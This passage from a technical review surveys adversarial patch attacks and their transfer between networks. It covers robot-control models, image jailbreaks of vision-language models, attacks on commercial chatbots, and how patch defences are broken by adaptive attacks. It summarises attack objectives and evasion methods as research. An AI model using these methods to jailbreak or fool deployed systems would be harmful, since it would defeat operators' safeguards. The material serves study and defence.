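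The number of free values cannot be the whole explanation either. Invisible noise covers the entire image, so in a 224 by 224 image it has about twenty times as many adjustable values as a 50 by 50 patch, though each can change only slightly. If free values alone caused overfitting, noise should transfer worse than patches, but in the same team's direct comparison it transferred much better.

The usual remedy for overfitting is more varied data, which here means more surrogates. The attacker adds up the error for the target class over M networks with weights θ₁ to θ_M:

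minimise over p: E[Σₘ L(A(p, x, l, r), t; θₘ)]

A is again the pasting operation. Pintor and colleagues used this objective to compute ten patches on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, then tested them on a pool of 127 networks. On ordinary networks other than these three, accuracy fell modestly and the target class ranked first less often than on the three used to compute the patches. But it appeared considerably more often among the top five or ten classes, so the patches raised its score even where they did not change the final answer.

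Labarbarie and colleagues enlarged an ensemble one network at a time, from ResNet-50 alone to three ResNets and a DenseNet, to measure what each extra surrogate adds. Even with all four, success on ConvNeXt and Swin did not rise significantly. An ensemble rules out only patterns its members disagree on, and these four older convolutional networks probably share many weaknesses. Ensembles that mix architectures may do better. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues aim for one patch that works on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, whether they are transformers or convolutional networks.

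### Strong disturbance of a few features

The comparison of noise and patches began as an attempt to make patches transfer. Researchers working on invisible noise had improved transfer by attacking a network's internal features instead of its final answer, and Labarbarie and colleagues applied the idea to patches in 2022. Their objective is

maximise over p: Σₗ Σₖ ‖(fₗ(x′)ₖ − fₗ(x)ₖ) ⊙ (1 − mₗ)‖₂

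Here x′ is the image with the patch, and fₗ(x)ₖ maps how strongly feature k in layer l responds at each position in the image. The mask mₗ marks where the patch lies, so that the objective ignores feature changes there. The attacker does not need to know the network's task, because the objective contains no classes.

A patch and an invisible noise pattern were computed on the last block of ResNet-50, and both were tested on ResNet-18. The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels and was placed in the top left corner. The table gives each network's accuracy on 10,000 images.

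| Input | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ResNet-18 (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 76.06% | 70.14% |
| Invisible noise | 16.13% | 33.19% |
| Patch | 0.69% | 62.99% |

The patch lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 75 percentage points and the victim's by 7, so about a tenth of the drop carried over. The noise lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 60 points and the victim's by 37, so about six tenths carried over. The experiment had no occlusion control, so part of the victim's 7-point drop may come from the patch covering a corner of the image.

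To find out why, the researchers recorded the fifty most disturbed features in each of 1,000 images. The patch mainly affected about 13% of the features, and 4.5% of all features were among the top fifty in at least half the images. Noise spread the disturbance more widely, and only 0.7% of features were in the top fifty that often. In total, the patch changed the features about eight times as much as noise did, mostly near its own position. On ResNet-18 this local disturbance almost disappeared.

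The researchers then made the patch target the features that the noise had disturbed most. On the surrogate, the disturbance of those features grew about tenfold, but the patch did not transfer any better. They report this without giving accuracy figures. They also tried to make the noise target the features that the patch had disturbed most, but mostly failed.

Choosing different features is therefore not a sufficient explanation, at least for this pair of networks. A subtler version remains possible. A patch and a noise pattern can disturb the same feature of ResNet-50 by different visual means, and ResNet-18 may respond to only one of them. The comparison also covers just two networks, and later tests on 26 classifiers show that transfer depends heavily on the choice of surrogate.

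### Moving representations towards another class

The 2022 patch pushed features away from their usual values in whatever direction the surrogate allowed. Labarbarie and colleagues' 2024 attack instead pushed them towards the values that images of the target class normally produce. Earlier work on invisible noise had used a single target image for this, but the result depended on which image the attacker chose. With patches computed on Swin-T, three different target images gave average success rates of 0.1%, 1.7% and 8.3% across the victim families.

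The newer method uses many target images. Let μ be the collection of representations of patched photographs and ν the collection of representations of photographs of the target class. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart these collections are:

W(μ, ν) = min over pairings of the average of ‖a − b‖²

Each pairing matches representations a from the first collection with representations b from the second, and the minimum is the cheapest way to move one collection onto the other. Finding it is known as an optimal transport problem. The attack makes this distance small in the chosen layers l and keeps the patch smooth with the total variation penalty:

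minimise over p: E[Σₗ W(μₗ, νₗ) + TV(p)]

In the test with Swin-T, this raised average success to 16.1%. It requires images of the target class, and success was lower with fewer of them.

The next table compares this method with Brown and colleagues' method, which raises the class score. Each figure is the share of images that the victim classified as the target class. "Own family" means other networks in the surrogate's family. "Other families" is the average over the remaining five, recalculated from the published rates.

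| Surrogate's family | Class score, own family | Class score, other families | Transport, own family | Transport, other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | 36.6% | 4.9% | 39.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50 with newer training | 9.6% | 5.6% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| EfficientNet | 29.9% | 12.6% | 32.0% | 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 1.0% | 0.5% | 25.1% | 6.8% |
| DeiT (transformers) | 11.5% | 1.7% | 39.5% | 11.7% |
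| Swin (transformers) | 6.2% | 1.3% | 49.1% | 15.6% |

As a control, the researchers pasted in pictures of real objects from the target class. These worked only 1.4% of the time, so the patches do more than add another object to the image.

The method's gain depends on which surrogates are compared. With a Swin surrogate, success on other families rises from 1.3% to 15.6%. With an EfficientNet surrogate, it falls slightly. An attacker who can choose any surrogate would use EfficientNet for the older method and Swin for the newer one, so switching methods would raise the success rate from 12.6% to 15.6%. A faster approximation of the Wasserstein distance, which compares the collections along 500 random directions, reaches 18.0%.

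Some of this gain comes from a stronger attack, not from better transfer. Class-score patches computed on ConvNeXt hardly work even on the other ConvNeXt network, so there is little success to transfer. The success rate on other families divided by the rate on the surrogate's own family roughly measures transfer. With the transport method, this ratio rises from 0.21 to 0.32 for patches computed on Swin but falls from 0.53 to 0.27 for those computed on ConvNeXt.

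The same caution applies to the printed patches, because they all came from Swin surrogates, which suit the transport method best and the older method, which targets the class score, very poorly. When the team filmed the patches beside a banana, a cup and a keyboard, the transport patches produced the target class "bird house" in up to 29.3% of cases, compared with under 2% for the class-score patches.

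### A patch that disables related robots

The largest reported gain from attacking representations comes from an attack on models that control robots. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their surrogate was OpenVLA, a public model with about seven billion weights. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds whenever the robot fails to complete its task.

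The method rests on an assumption about how the features of two models are related. Let z(x) be the surrogate's features for an image and g(x) the victim's. Lu and colleagues assume that a single matrix A converts one into the other, apart from an error e(x):

g(x) = z(x)·A + e(x)

They fitted such a map, and it accounted for about 65% of the variation in the victim's features (R² ≈ 0.65). They also looked for directions in the two sets of features that vary together, and the best-matched directions had correlations close to 1.

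Now suppose a patch changes the surrogate's features by Δz and the victim's by Δg. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives Δg = Δz·A + Δe. If the change in the error is never larger than some limit η, it follows that

‖Δg‖₂ ≥ σ_min(A)·‖Δz‖₂ − η

The number σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can scale any change. If σ_min(A) = 0.5, η = 2 and the surrogate's features change by 10, the victim's features must change by at least 3. A larger change on the surrogate raises this minimum.

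The inequality guarantees nothing if σ_min(A) is close to zero or η is large, and neither the R² nor the correlations rule this out. The high correlations describe the directions that match best, but σ_min(A) depends on the direction that A preserves least. The map must also hold for patched images, which a network may represent very differently from ordinary ones. Even a large change in the victim's features may not make the robot fail. The inequality is therefore more a reason to try the attack than a prediction of how well it will work.

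Lu and colleagues maximise a sum of four terms:

maximise over p: ‖Δz‖₁ + λ₁·C + λ₂·H + λ₃·S

The first term sums the size of the change across all the surrogate's features. C is a contrastive term that turns each patched image's representation away from that of its clean version. H draws attention from the instruction's most important words to the patch. S makes the patch's representation more like phrases such as "pick up" and "left" and less like the actual instruction.

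They also imitate a robust surrogate, because adversarially training a model this large would take too much compute. Before each round of updates to the patch, they compute an invisible change of up to 2/255 per pixel that weakens the patch's effect, then improve the patch with that change in place.

The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and did not cover any objects. The tests used LIBERO, a robot simulator with four groups of ten tasks, and each average covers 400 attempts. The first two victim models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which other researchers made from OpenVLA using an improved training method. The third, π0, has a different architecture and different training data. Lu and colleagues computed patches on two versions of the surrogate, one trained in simulation and one on recordings of real robots. They label results from the second version "physical", although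 those tests also ran in the simulator.

| Victim | Surrogate's training | Task success, no patch | With six earlier objectives | With the new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | Simulation | 98.25% | 41.25–69.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | Real robots | 98.25% | 65.00–91.25% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group of tasks | Simulation | 97.00% | 60.75–78.25% | 43.50% |
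| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group of tasks | Real robots | 97.00% | 84.50–90.25% | 61.50% |
| π0 | Simulation | 92.00% | 88.50–92.00% | 86.00% |
| π0 | Real robots | 92.00% | 89.00–93.50% | 83.50% |

In the first row, the new patch makes the robot fail almost every task. In white-box tests on OpenVLA, the surrogate, the new patch left 0.5% of tasks successful, while some earlier patches left between 0% and 0.5%. The new patch does better because it keeps much more of its effect on OpenVLA-OFT, not because it attacks the surrogate more strongly. Lu and colleagues observe that one type of earlier patch came to resemble the robot's own gripper, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

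They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the same victims and surrogate as in the fourth row. Under the full method, the victims still succeeded at 61.50% of tasks. Removing both feature terms, ‖Δz‖₁ and C, raised success to 85.75%, so the patch lost about two thirds of its effect and did no better than the best earlier objective. Removing only C raised success to 70.75%.

Removing any of the other parts changed the result by only one or two points. With 400 attempts per average, differences of that size may be due to chance. One of these parts was the imitation of a robust surrogate, and removing it raised task success from 61.50% to 62.25%. A stronger invisible change of 4/255 lowered task success to 58.00%, also a small difference. The ablation therefore supports attacking representations, but gives almost no support to imitating a robust surrogate as a substitute for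 adversarial training. It did not test a surrogate that was actually adversarially trained.

The first four rows describe transfer within a family. OpenVLA-OFT started from OpenVLA's weights, so the two models' features are likely to be related, as the linear assumption requires. On π0, the patch reduced task success by only 6 or 8.5 points. A patch of random noise reduced OpenVLA's success by about 5 points, from 76.5% to 71.7%, but Lu and colleagues report no such control for π0. Much of the loss on π0 could therefore come from having any unfamiliar square in view. The new patch beat the best earlier one on π0 by 2.5 points in one case, which is within chance, and by 5.5 in the other.

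π0 may still be vulnerable to visible attacks, although the OpenVLA patch had little effect on it. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres in the workspace of simulated two-armed robots. They had computed the pattern by querying both π0 and RDT, another robot model, so the test did not involve transfer. The ball reduced π0's success by an average of 39.9 percentage points on 13 tasks in uncluttered scenes. They did not test a plain ball, so some of this drop may come from the obstruction. The tasks and simulator also differ from those in LIBERO. Still, the drop is several times what the OpenVLA patch caused, which suggests that π0 has weaknesses that a patch computed on OpenVLA mostly does not exploit.

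## Transfer of adversarial images between vision-language models

The patch that disabled OpenVLA's close relatives barely affected π0, a robot model with a different design. Researchers who looked for a single image that would work on many vision-language models had similarly little success. Yet others report images that fool commercial models whose weights they have never seen. These results are easier to compare if we know how a model passes an image to the part that writes the answer.

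### How an image reaches the language part

Many vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder V, often CLIP's, cuts the image into squares and computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. A small network called a projector, P, then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. In many models with seven or eight billion weights, that length is 4,096. For an image x and a question T, the language model receives one long sequence:

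[P(V(x)); E(T)]

E(T) contains the question's vectors, which come from a fixed table with one entry per word or piece of a word. Image vectors, which don't come from a table, can take a far wider range of values.

Developers usually train the projector to connect an existing encoder to an existing language model, often adjusting the language model as well. Researchers call this the adapter design. Two models built from the same encoder and language model can therefore have quite different projectors. The main alternative, early fusion, trains one network on images and text together, and most of the largest commercial models use it.

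### Images that worked only on the models they were made for

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for images that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Each image had to be universal, meaning that it worked for many different requests, and its 512 by 512 pixels could take any colour. The researchers used more than 40 adapter models with public weights, including 18 they built themselves. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, rated how harmful and useful each answer was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%.

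They first computed images on single models, 30 in all. Every image worked on its own model, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been safety-trained. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

Using more surrogates did not help the images transfer. For each of three groups of eight models, the researchers computed one image that worked on all eight, but it did not work on any model outside the group. Finding an image for eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model, so the additional models evidently did little to narrow the choice of image.

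Schaeffer and colleagues then tried pairs of nearly identical models. Four models had the same encoder, language model and initial projector, but three of them were trained on extra data in addition to everything the first had seen. An image computed on the first model raised that model's score to about 87.5%, and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. If the first model also started from about 15%, between a third and three fifths of the increase transferred.

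This partial transfer faded as training continued. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data still had some effect on the same model after 1.25 or 1.5 passes. After three passes, the model scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without it.

An attacker who has many models closely related to the victim can do much better. The researchers collected nine near-identical models. In each test, they left out one as the victim and computed an image on the other eight. The victim's score came close to the maximum in every case but one. The exception was a model trained in two stages, first the projector alone and then the projector together with the language model. It had the same starting weights as the others, but no image transferred to it. Since the first stage changes only the projector, this suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the projector maps images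 into the language model.

The researchers also suggest that an image offers so much freedom that an optimiser can find one that works on eight particular models and no others. An attack made of 20 words or word pieces, from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10^104 possible versions, while a 512 by 512 colour image has about 10^1,900,000. As with patches, this freedom cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the images that fool commercial models also have up to about 10^229,000 possible versions, even though they are 224 by 224 pixels and each colour value can change by at most 16 steps out of 255.

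### Two networks with rotated representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation. They distinguish between attacks that change a network's input and attacks that change its internal representation. Suppose a network computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a representation of H numbers, and the readout vector w gives the weight of each number in the output. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A second network uses a transformed representation and a readout vector that compensates for the transformation:

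φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The second network's output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x), so the two networks agree on every input, including any altered input x + δ. An attack on the input therefore harms both equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds the same vector δ to both representations. The first output changes by w · δ and the second by w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ), which is generally different. For example, suppose w = (2, 0), φ(x) = (3, 1) and Q is a quarter turn anticlockwise. Then w̃ = (0, −2) and φ̃(x) = (1, −3), and both networks output 6. Adding (1, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 8 but leaves the second at 6.

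To find out how much of an attack carries over in general, let Q be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and let the attacker add any vector of length up to ε. The best choice against the first network points along the readout vector, δ = εw/‖w‖. It changes the first output by ε‖w‖ and the second by εw · (Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second change by the first gives

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

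A rotation preserves length, so R is the cosine of the angle θ between the readout vector and its rotated copy. Gupta and colleagues call R the transfer ratio. Unlike the transfer rate, which compares success rates, R compares changes in the output and can be negative.

If the rotation is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H, and the typical size of R is 1/√H. Its average absolute value is slightly smaller:

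E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4,096, the typical size of R is 1/64, or about 0.0156. Its average size is about 0.0125, so the second output moves on average only about 1.25% as far as the first, and half the time in the wrong direction. The chance that |R| is at least t is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is under three in a billion for t = 0.1.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would make the classifiers output a different class they had chosen. They applied this change either to the pixels or to the representation in one of four layers.

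Changes to the pixels worked about as well on other classifiers as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Changes to a representation worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on other classifiers. Some changes made at the first of the four layers did transfer, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much there. Using larger changes or more surrogates, up to seven, did not improve transfer.

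For language models, the researchers computed 80 vectors and inserted them in front of the vectors for the user's words. No text corresponds to these vectors, so the attack is on the representation. The researchers tested eight models in three groups, so that every model in a group used vectors of the same length. The attacks often worked on the model they were made for (the surrogate) but very rarely on the others. Their success on the surrogate also varied a lot between runs, which the researchers list as a limitation.

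The same kind of attack transferred well among a Llama model and 12 copies of it that had a little further training. For any two of these 13 models, the average cosine similarity between their representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models by how each one's representations of different texts relate to each other. It was above 0.99 for the related versions, but also about 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Rotating one model's representations changes their cosine similarity to the other's but not the CKA. Pairs with high CKA and low cosine similarity therefore look rather like the networks in the proof, with representations that have similar structure but different orientation.

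Text attacks on vision-language models gave different results. The researchers computed each string of text on two adapter models, the surrogates, and tested it on 14 others, without using any images. Some strings worked every time on some victims and never on others. They tended to work better when the victim's language model came from the same family as the surrogates', but sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

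### An image is also an input

On this account, text is the real input of a vision-language model, and an image acts more like a change to the representation inside the model's language part. This distinction is meant to explain why text attacks transfer and Schaeffer and colleagues' images do not. But the proof does not establish this comparison, because an attacker who sends an image changes pixels, which are also an input.

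Two models that differed only by a rotation would be equally vulnerable to the same image. Suppose altered pixels change the first network's representation by Δ. The second network processes the same pixels, so its representation changes by Q⁻¹Δ and its output by w̃ · Q⁻¹Δ = w · Δ, the same change as in the first network's output. Rotation weakens an attack only if the attacker copies Δ itself into the second network. The failed transfers must therefore come from differences that the proof leaves out, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than rotations.

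Just after the projector, no two of the vision-language models they compared had similar representations of the same images, but by the last layer, models with the same language part had very similar ones. When the researchers bypassed every encoder and projector by directly attacking the vectors after the projector, using only the language part, the attack transferred to other models. Since sharing an encoder had not helped Schaeffer and colleagues, and their two-stage model also resisted transfer, the projector is the most likely obstacle. However, this evidence covers only adapter models. In a separate study, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues also found poor transfer between early-fusion models, which have no such projector.

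Attacks on the input do not always transfer. The patch that Labarbarie and colleagues computed on ResNet-50 lost most of its effect on ResNet-18. The ten CIFAR-10 classifiers shared an architecture and a training set and had nearly the same accuracy, so they probably computed much more similar functions than most pairs of networks do. The experiment on these classifiers supports the claim that attacks on the input can transfer, but it doesn't show how often they transfer between different architectures.

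The patch computed on OpenVLA transferred well to OpenVLA-OFT, although its objective was to disturb the surrogate's representations. This is consistent with the account because Lu and colleagues used representations only to calculate the patch. They delivered the attack through pixels, and each victim computed its own representation of them. In the terms of the proof, this is an attack on the input, which can transfer if the two models process the patch similarly.

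### Images that fool commercial models

Several later papers report much better transfer to models with secret weights. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, with claimed success rates of over 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Several of the same researchers improved the method in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and tested it on recent models, including GPT-6 Astra.

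These attacks start from a photograph x and a second, unrelated target image x_t. They look for a small change δ that makes a set of N image encoders V₁ to V_N represent the photograph like the target image:

maximise over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Vᵢ(x + δ), Vᵢ(x_t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

M-Attack compares randomly chosen crops of the two images instead of the whole images. Zhao and colleagues found that this makes the optimisation erratic. Even when two successive crops overlapped heavily, the gradients in the shared area pointed in almost unrelated directions, because a small shift changes which pixels fall into each of the squares a transformer divides an image into. They therefore average the gradient over ten crops at every step and add two images whose content is similar to the target's. The success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose from 40% with M-Attack to 60% with their method.

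Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, try to change the parts of a photograph that matter most to a vision-language model. To find these parts, they cover different regions and measure how the answers of an open model, Qwen3-VL, change. The attack then allows larger changes in the most influential regions. It uses eight image encoders as surrogates and never queries the commercial victim model while preparing the image.

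Both papers tested 100 pairs of images in their main comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs for which a language model judged the victim model's description similar enough to the target image, and the share for which the description matched every keyword chosen for the target.

| Study | Victim | Judged similar | All keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% |
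| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 93% | 19% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 16% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 10% |

Most of the gain from choosing regions was on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where six earlier attacks had succeeded at most 20% of the time. On GPT-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, M-Attack and another earlier method already did about as well as the attack that chose regions. One version of the attack queried the victim model to find the important regions. Removing this step cut success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70% to 19%, but on GPT-5 only from 97% to 91%.

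Newer models are not always harder to fool. The original M-Attack reached 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one paper and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other, but the papers used different target images and judges. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Zhao and colleagues' full method scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison and 68% in later tests.

*ADVEDM* (2025) tests two attacks that target chosen objects in a scene, using four image encoders as surrogates. Their success fell by about 20% and 30% on commercial models, compared with tests in which the attacker knew part of the victim model. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the attacker alters both an image and its caption, and the victim model has to decide whether they match. The best attack succeeded about 73% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 72% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 35% on GPT-5 Nano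 and 50% on GPT-5 Mini. Because the attack also changes the text, these rates do not show how much the image contributes.

### Why the results differ

Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible. The later successes do not refute their experiments, because the two groups of studies differ in several ways.

The later work has an easier goal. To give a wrong description, the victim model only has to treat one photograph as though it showed something else, which is close to what its vision encoder already does. Schaeffer and colleagues' images had to override the model's behaviour for any request, which a new scene in the picture would not achieve. The successful images are also computed for a single pair of pictures, so they do not have to be universal. Gupta and colleagues mention both differences when discussing earlier reports of transfer, but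 say it is unclear which matters more.

The surrogates also differ. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised through entire vision-language models, including the projectors, whereas the later attacks rely mainly on image encoders. The objective in these later attacks is the cosine similarity between two images in the same encoder, which does not change if both representations are rotated. The attack can therefore transfer to a victim whose encoder produces roughly the same similarities between images as the surrogates, even if its representations are rotated relative to theirs. This could explain why these attacks succeed, but none of the papers tests it by changing the surrogate while keeping the goal fixed.

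The choice of encoders affects how well an attack transfers. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, an older attack computed on a single CLIP encoder succeeded no more than 3% of the time. Their method used four CLIP encoders, and adding two models of other types raised its success on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%.

Reported success rates also depend on how researchers measure success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use a lenient measure, counting an attack as successful if the similarity score reaches 0.3, and far fewer descriptions contain all three keywords. Their measure has some validity, since human raters agreed with it on 93.7% of 300 samples and weak attacks scored only a few per cent. But descriptions that only partly resemble the target can also pass, so a 93% success rate on GPT-5 does not mean that GPT-5 described the target image accurately 93% of the time.

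Differences in how success was measured also explain part of an earlier disagreement over whether images meant to override refusals transfer between models. Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that such images transfer between open models. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report how the victim models answered without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues tried one of these published examples on the same victim model without the image and got nearly the same answer.

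The results on commercial models are weak evidence about patches, because most of them come from faint changes spread over the whole image. In earlier tests on classifiers, such changes transferred much better than a patch. To find out whether a patch could fool a commercial model as often, researchers would have to compute one with the same encoders and goal and compare its effect with that of an ordinary picture pasted in the same place.

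## Defences against patches

Even a patch that transfers to the victim model can fail if the model's operator has added a defence. The operator can search each image for a patch and remove it, or train the network on images that contain patches. The hardest test for both methods is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits, adaptive or not, can change the output.

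### Finding the patch and removing it

Early defences exploited the static-like look of computed patches by searching for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Local Gradients Smoothing* dims the areas where those changes are largest:

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ·g(x))

Here g(x) is a map of how sharply the image x changes at each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the dimming. With λ = 1, a pixel where g(x) is 0.8 keeps a fifth of its brightness, while a smooth area of sky does not change.

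Digital watermarking, a defence from the same year, measures how strongly each pixel affects the network's error and masks areas where many pixels have a large effect. In an ordinary photograph, those areas usually contain the object itself, so masking them reduces accuracy. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports a 22.8% loss of accuracy on clean images.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested both defences on ImageNet classifiers, first with an attack that ignored the defence and then with one that took it into account. The table gives the share of images that the defended network still classified correctly.

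| Defence | Attack | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing | Adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The adaptive attacks were simple. For gradient smoothing, Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing step when they computed the patch's gradient, so the optimiser found patterns that still worked after smoothing. Digital watermarking either masks a pixel or leaves it alone, so it has no useful gradient. For that defence, they ran the real masking step on each image but calculated the gradient as though it had changed nothing. The attacks broke both defences even though the patches could appear only in the corners of the image.

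Later methods use other signs of a patch. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and repaints them. SAC trains a separate network to outline patches. *Jujutsu* (2021) first detects an attack and then tries to restore the correct prediction. Such methods are hard to compare, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) argues that there are too few collections of patches for benchmarking detection.

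An attacker can also make the patch less unusual. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) observed that a simple classifier can learn to recognise most existing patches. They added two penalties to the attack's objective, one for the patch's area and one for texture that differs from the original image.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, produce patches that people rarely notice. Their program looks for a place that affects the network's output and has enough texture to hide changes. It then adjusts the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their base colour. The patch covers 14% of the image, yet 28 participants picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time.

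Dutta and Zhang computed these patches on ResNet-50 without tuning them to any defence, then passed the images through six removal methods. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified as a toaster.

| Defence | How it looks for the patch | Brown and colleagues' patch | Low-visibility patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Entropy | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | Pixels important to the network | 0.0% | 99.8% |
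| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | Pixels important to the network | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | Diffusion model | 33.2% | 98.6% |

Several of these methods work well against conspicuous patches, so they may still stop an attacker who downloads an old pattern. They fail here because they depend on the patch being conspicuous, which this attack does not require. In about 70% of the images, the point that most influenced the network's answer lay outside the patch. This is further evidence against the claim that a patch works by being the most salient thing in the picture. The attack is limited because Dutta and Zhang compute a new patch for each image and use the network's weights. Printed versions succeeded 70% of the time.

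The last two defences in the table use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses one to protect object detectors without first locating the patch. It divides the image into a checkerboard, and the model repaints the white squares using the black ones as context, then repaints the black squares using the original white ones. Joining the repainted squares gives a complete new image.

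The program then measures how much each pixel has changed and sorts the pixels into two groups by the size of the change. It keeps the original pixels in the group that changed little and uses the repainted ones in the group that changed a lot. A patch should fall into the group that changed a lot because the diffusion model learned from ordinary photographs and is unlikely to reproduce it. The sorting always produces two groups, so the program also repaints part of every clean image. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because repainting replaces the content instead of deleting it.

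They report an overall mean average precision of 89.3% against hiding attacks, and the defence lowered the success rate of untargeted appearing attacks to 24.8%. They also report strong robustness to adaptive attacks by someone who knows both the detector's weights and the defence. That claim deserves some caution until other researchers have tried to break the method, because the inventors of gradient smoothing also reported that their defence resisted an adaptive attack.

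### When the patch becomes an outfit

Most of these defences were developed for moderately sized patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger patch against Faster R-CNN protected by feature norm clipping. This defence limits the strength of the network's features at each position, because patches tend to produce unusually strong ones.

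Clipping worked against patches of the size that Thys and colleagues had used. The defended detector kept an average precision above 53 even against an adaptive patch, while the undefended one fell to 37.3. When the patch was one and a half times as wide, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one against an adaptive patch. A patch designed without considering the defence still left average precision above 60, so a test without an adaptive attack would not have revealed the failure.

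A person can't easily carry a board that large, so Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers. They optimised it on a three-dimensional model of a person, using several defended detectors at once. Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96.06% of frames. With each of nine defences, including gradient smoothing, Jedi and SAC, it still missed them in more than 64%.

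Most of this effect came from the pattern. In digital tests, the undefended detector had an average precision of 88.5 when the clothes had a random texture and 0.03 when they had the computed pattern. Even perfect detection of the pattern might not solve the problem, because masking the whole outfit would leave little of the person for the detector to find.

### Training on patched images

A network can also learn to ignore patches. The objective is that of ordinary adversarial training, with a pasted patch in place of invisible noise:

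minimise over θ: E[max over p, l of L(A(p, x, l), y; θ)]

A is again the pasting operation, and L is the network's error. In principle, the defender should compute the worst possible patch for every image each time the weights change. That would take far too long, so researchers compute a few patches, train the network on images containing them, and then compute new patches against the retrained network.

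Training on invisible noise gives little practical protection against visible attacks. One of the nine defended detectors had trained on max-norm changes of up to 4/255. Its average precision was 93.7 with a random clothing texture but 6.0 with an adaptive one, only slightly better than the undefended detector's 0.03.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained on actual patches. They optimised patches and YOLOv10 detectors against each other in turns:

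1. Compute patches that hide people from the current detector.
2. Train a detector on COCO with these patches pasted onto about a quarter of the people.
3. Compute new patches against that hardened detector, and repeat.

If too many of the people in the training images have patches, the detector learns that a patch is part of a person and detects people who are not there. The training has little effect if too few have them.

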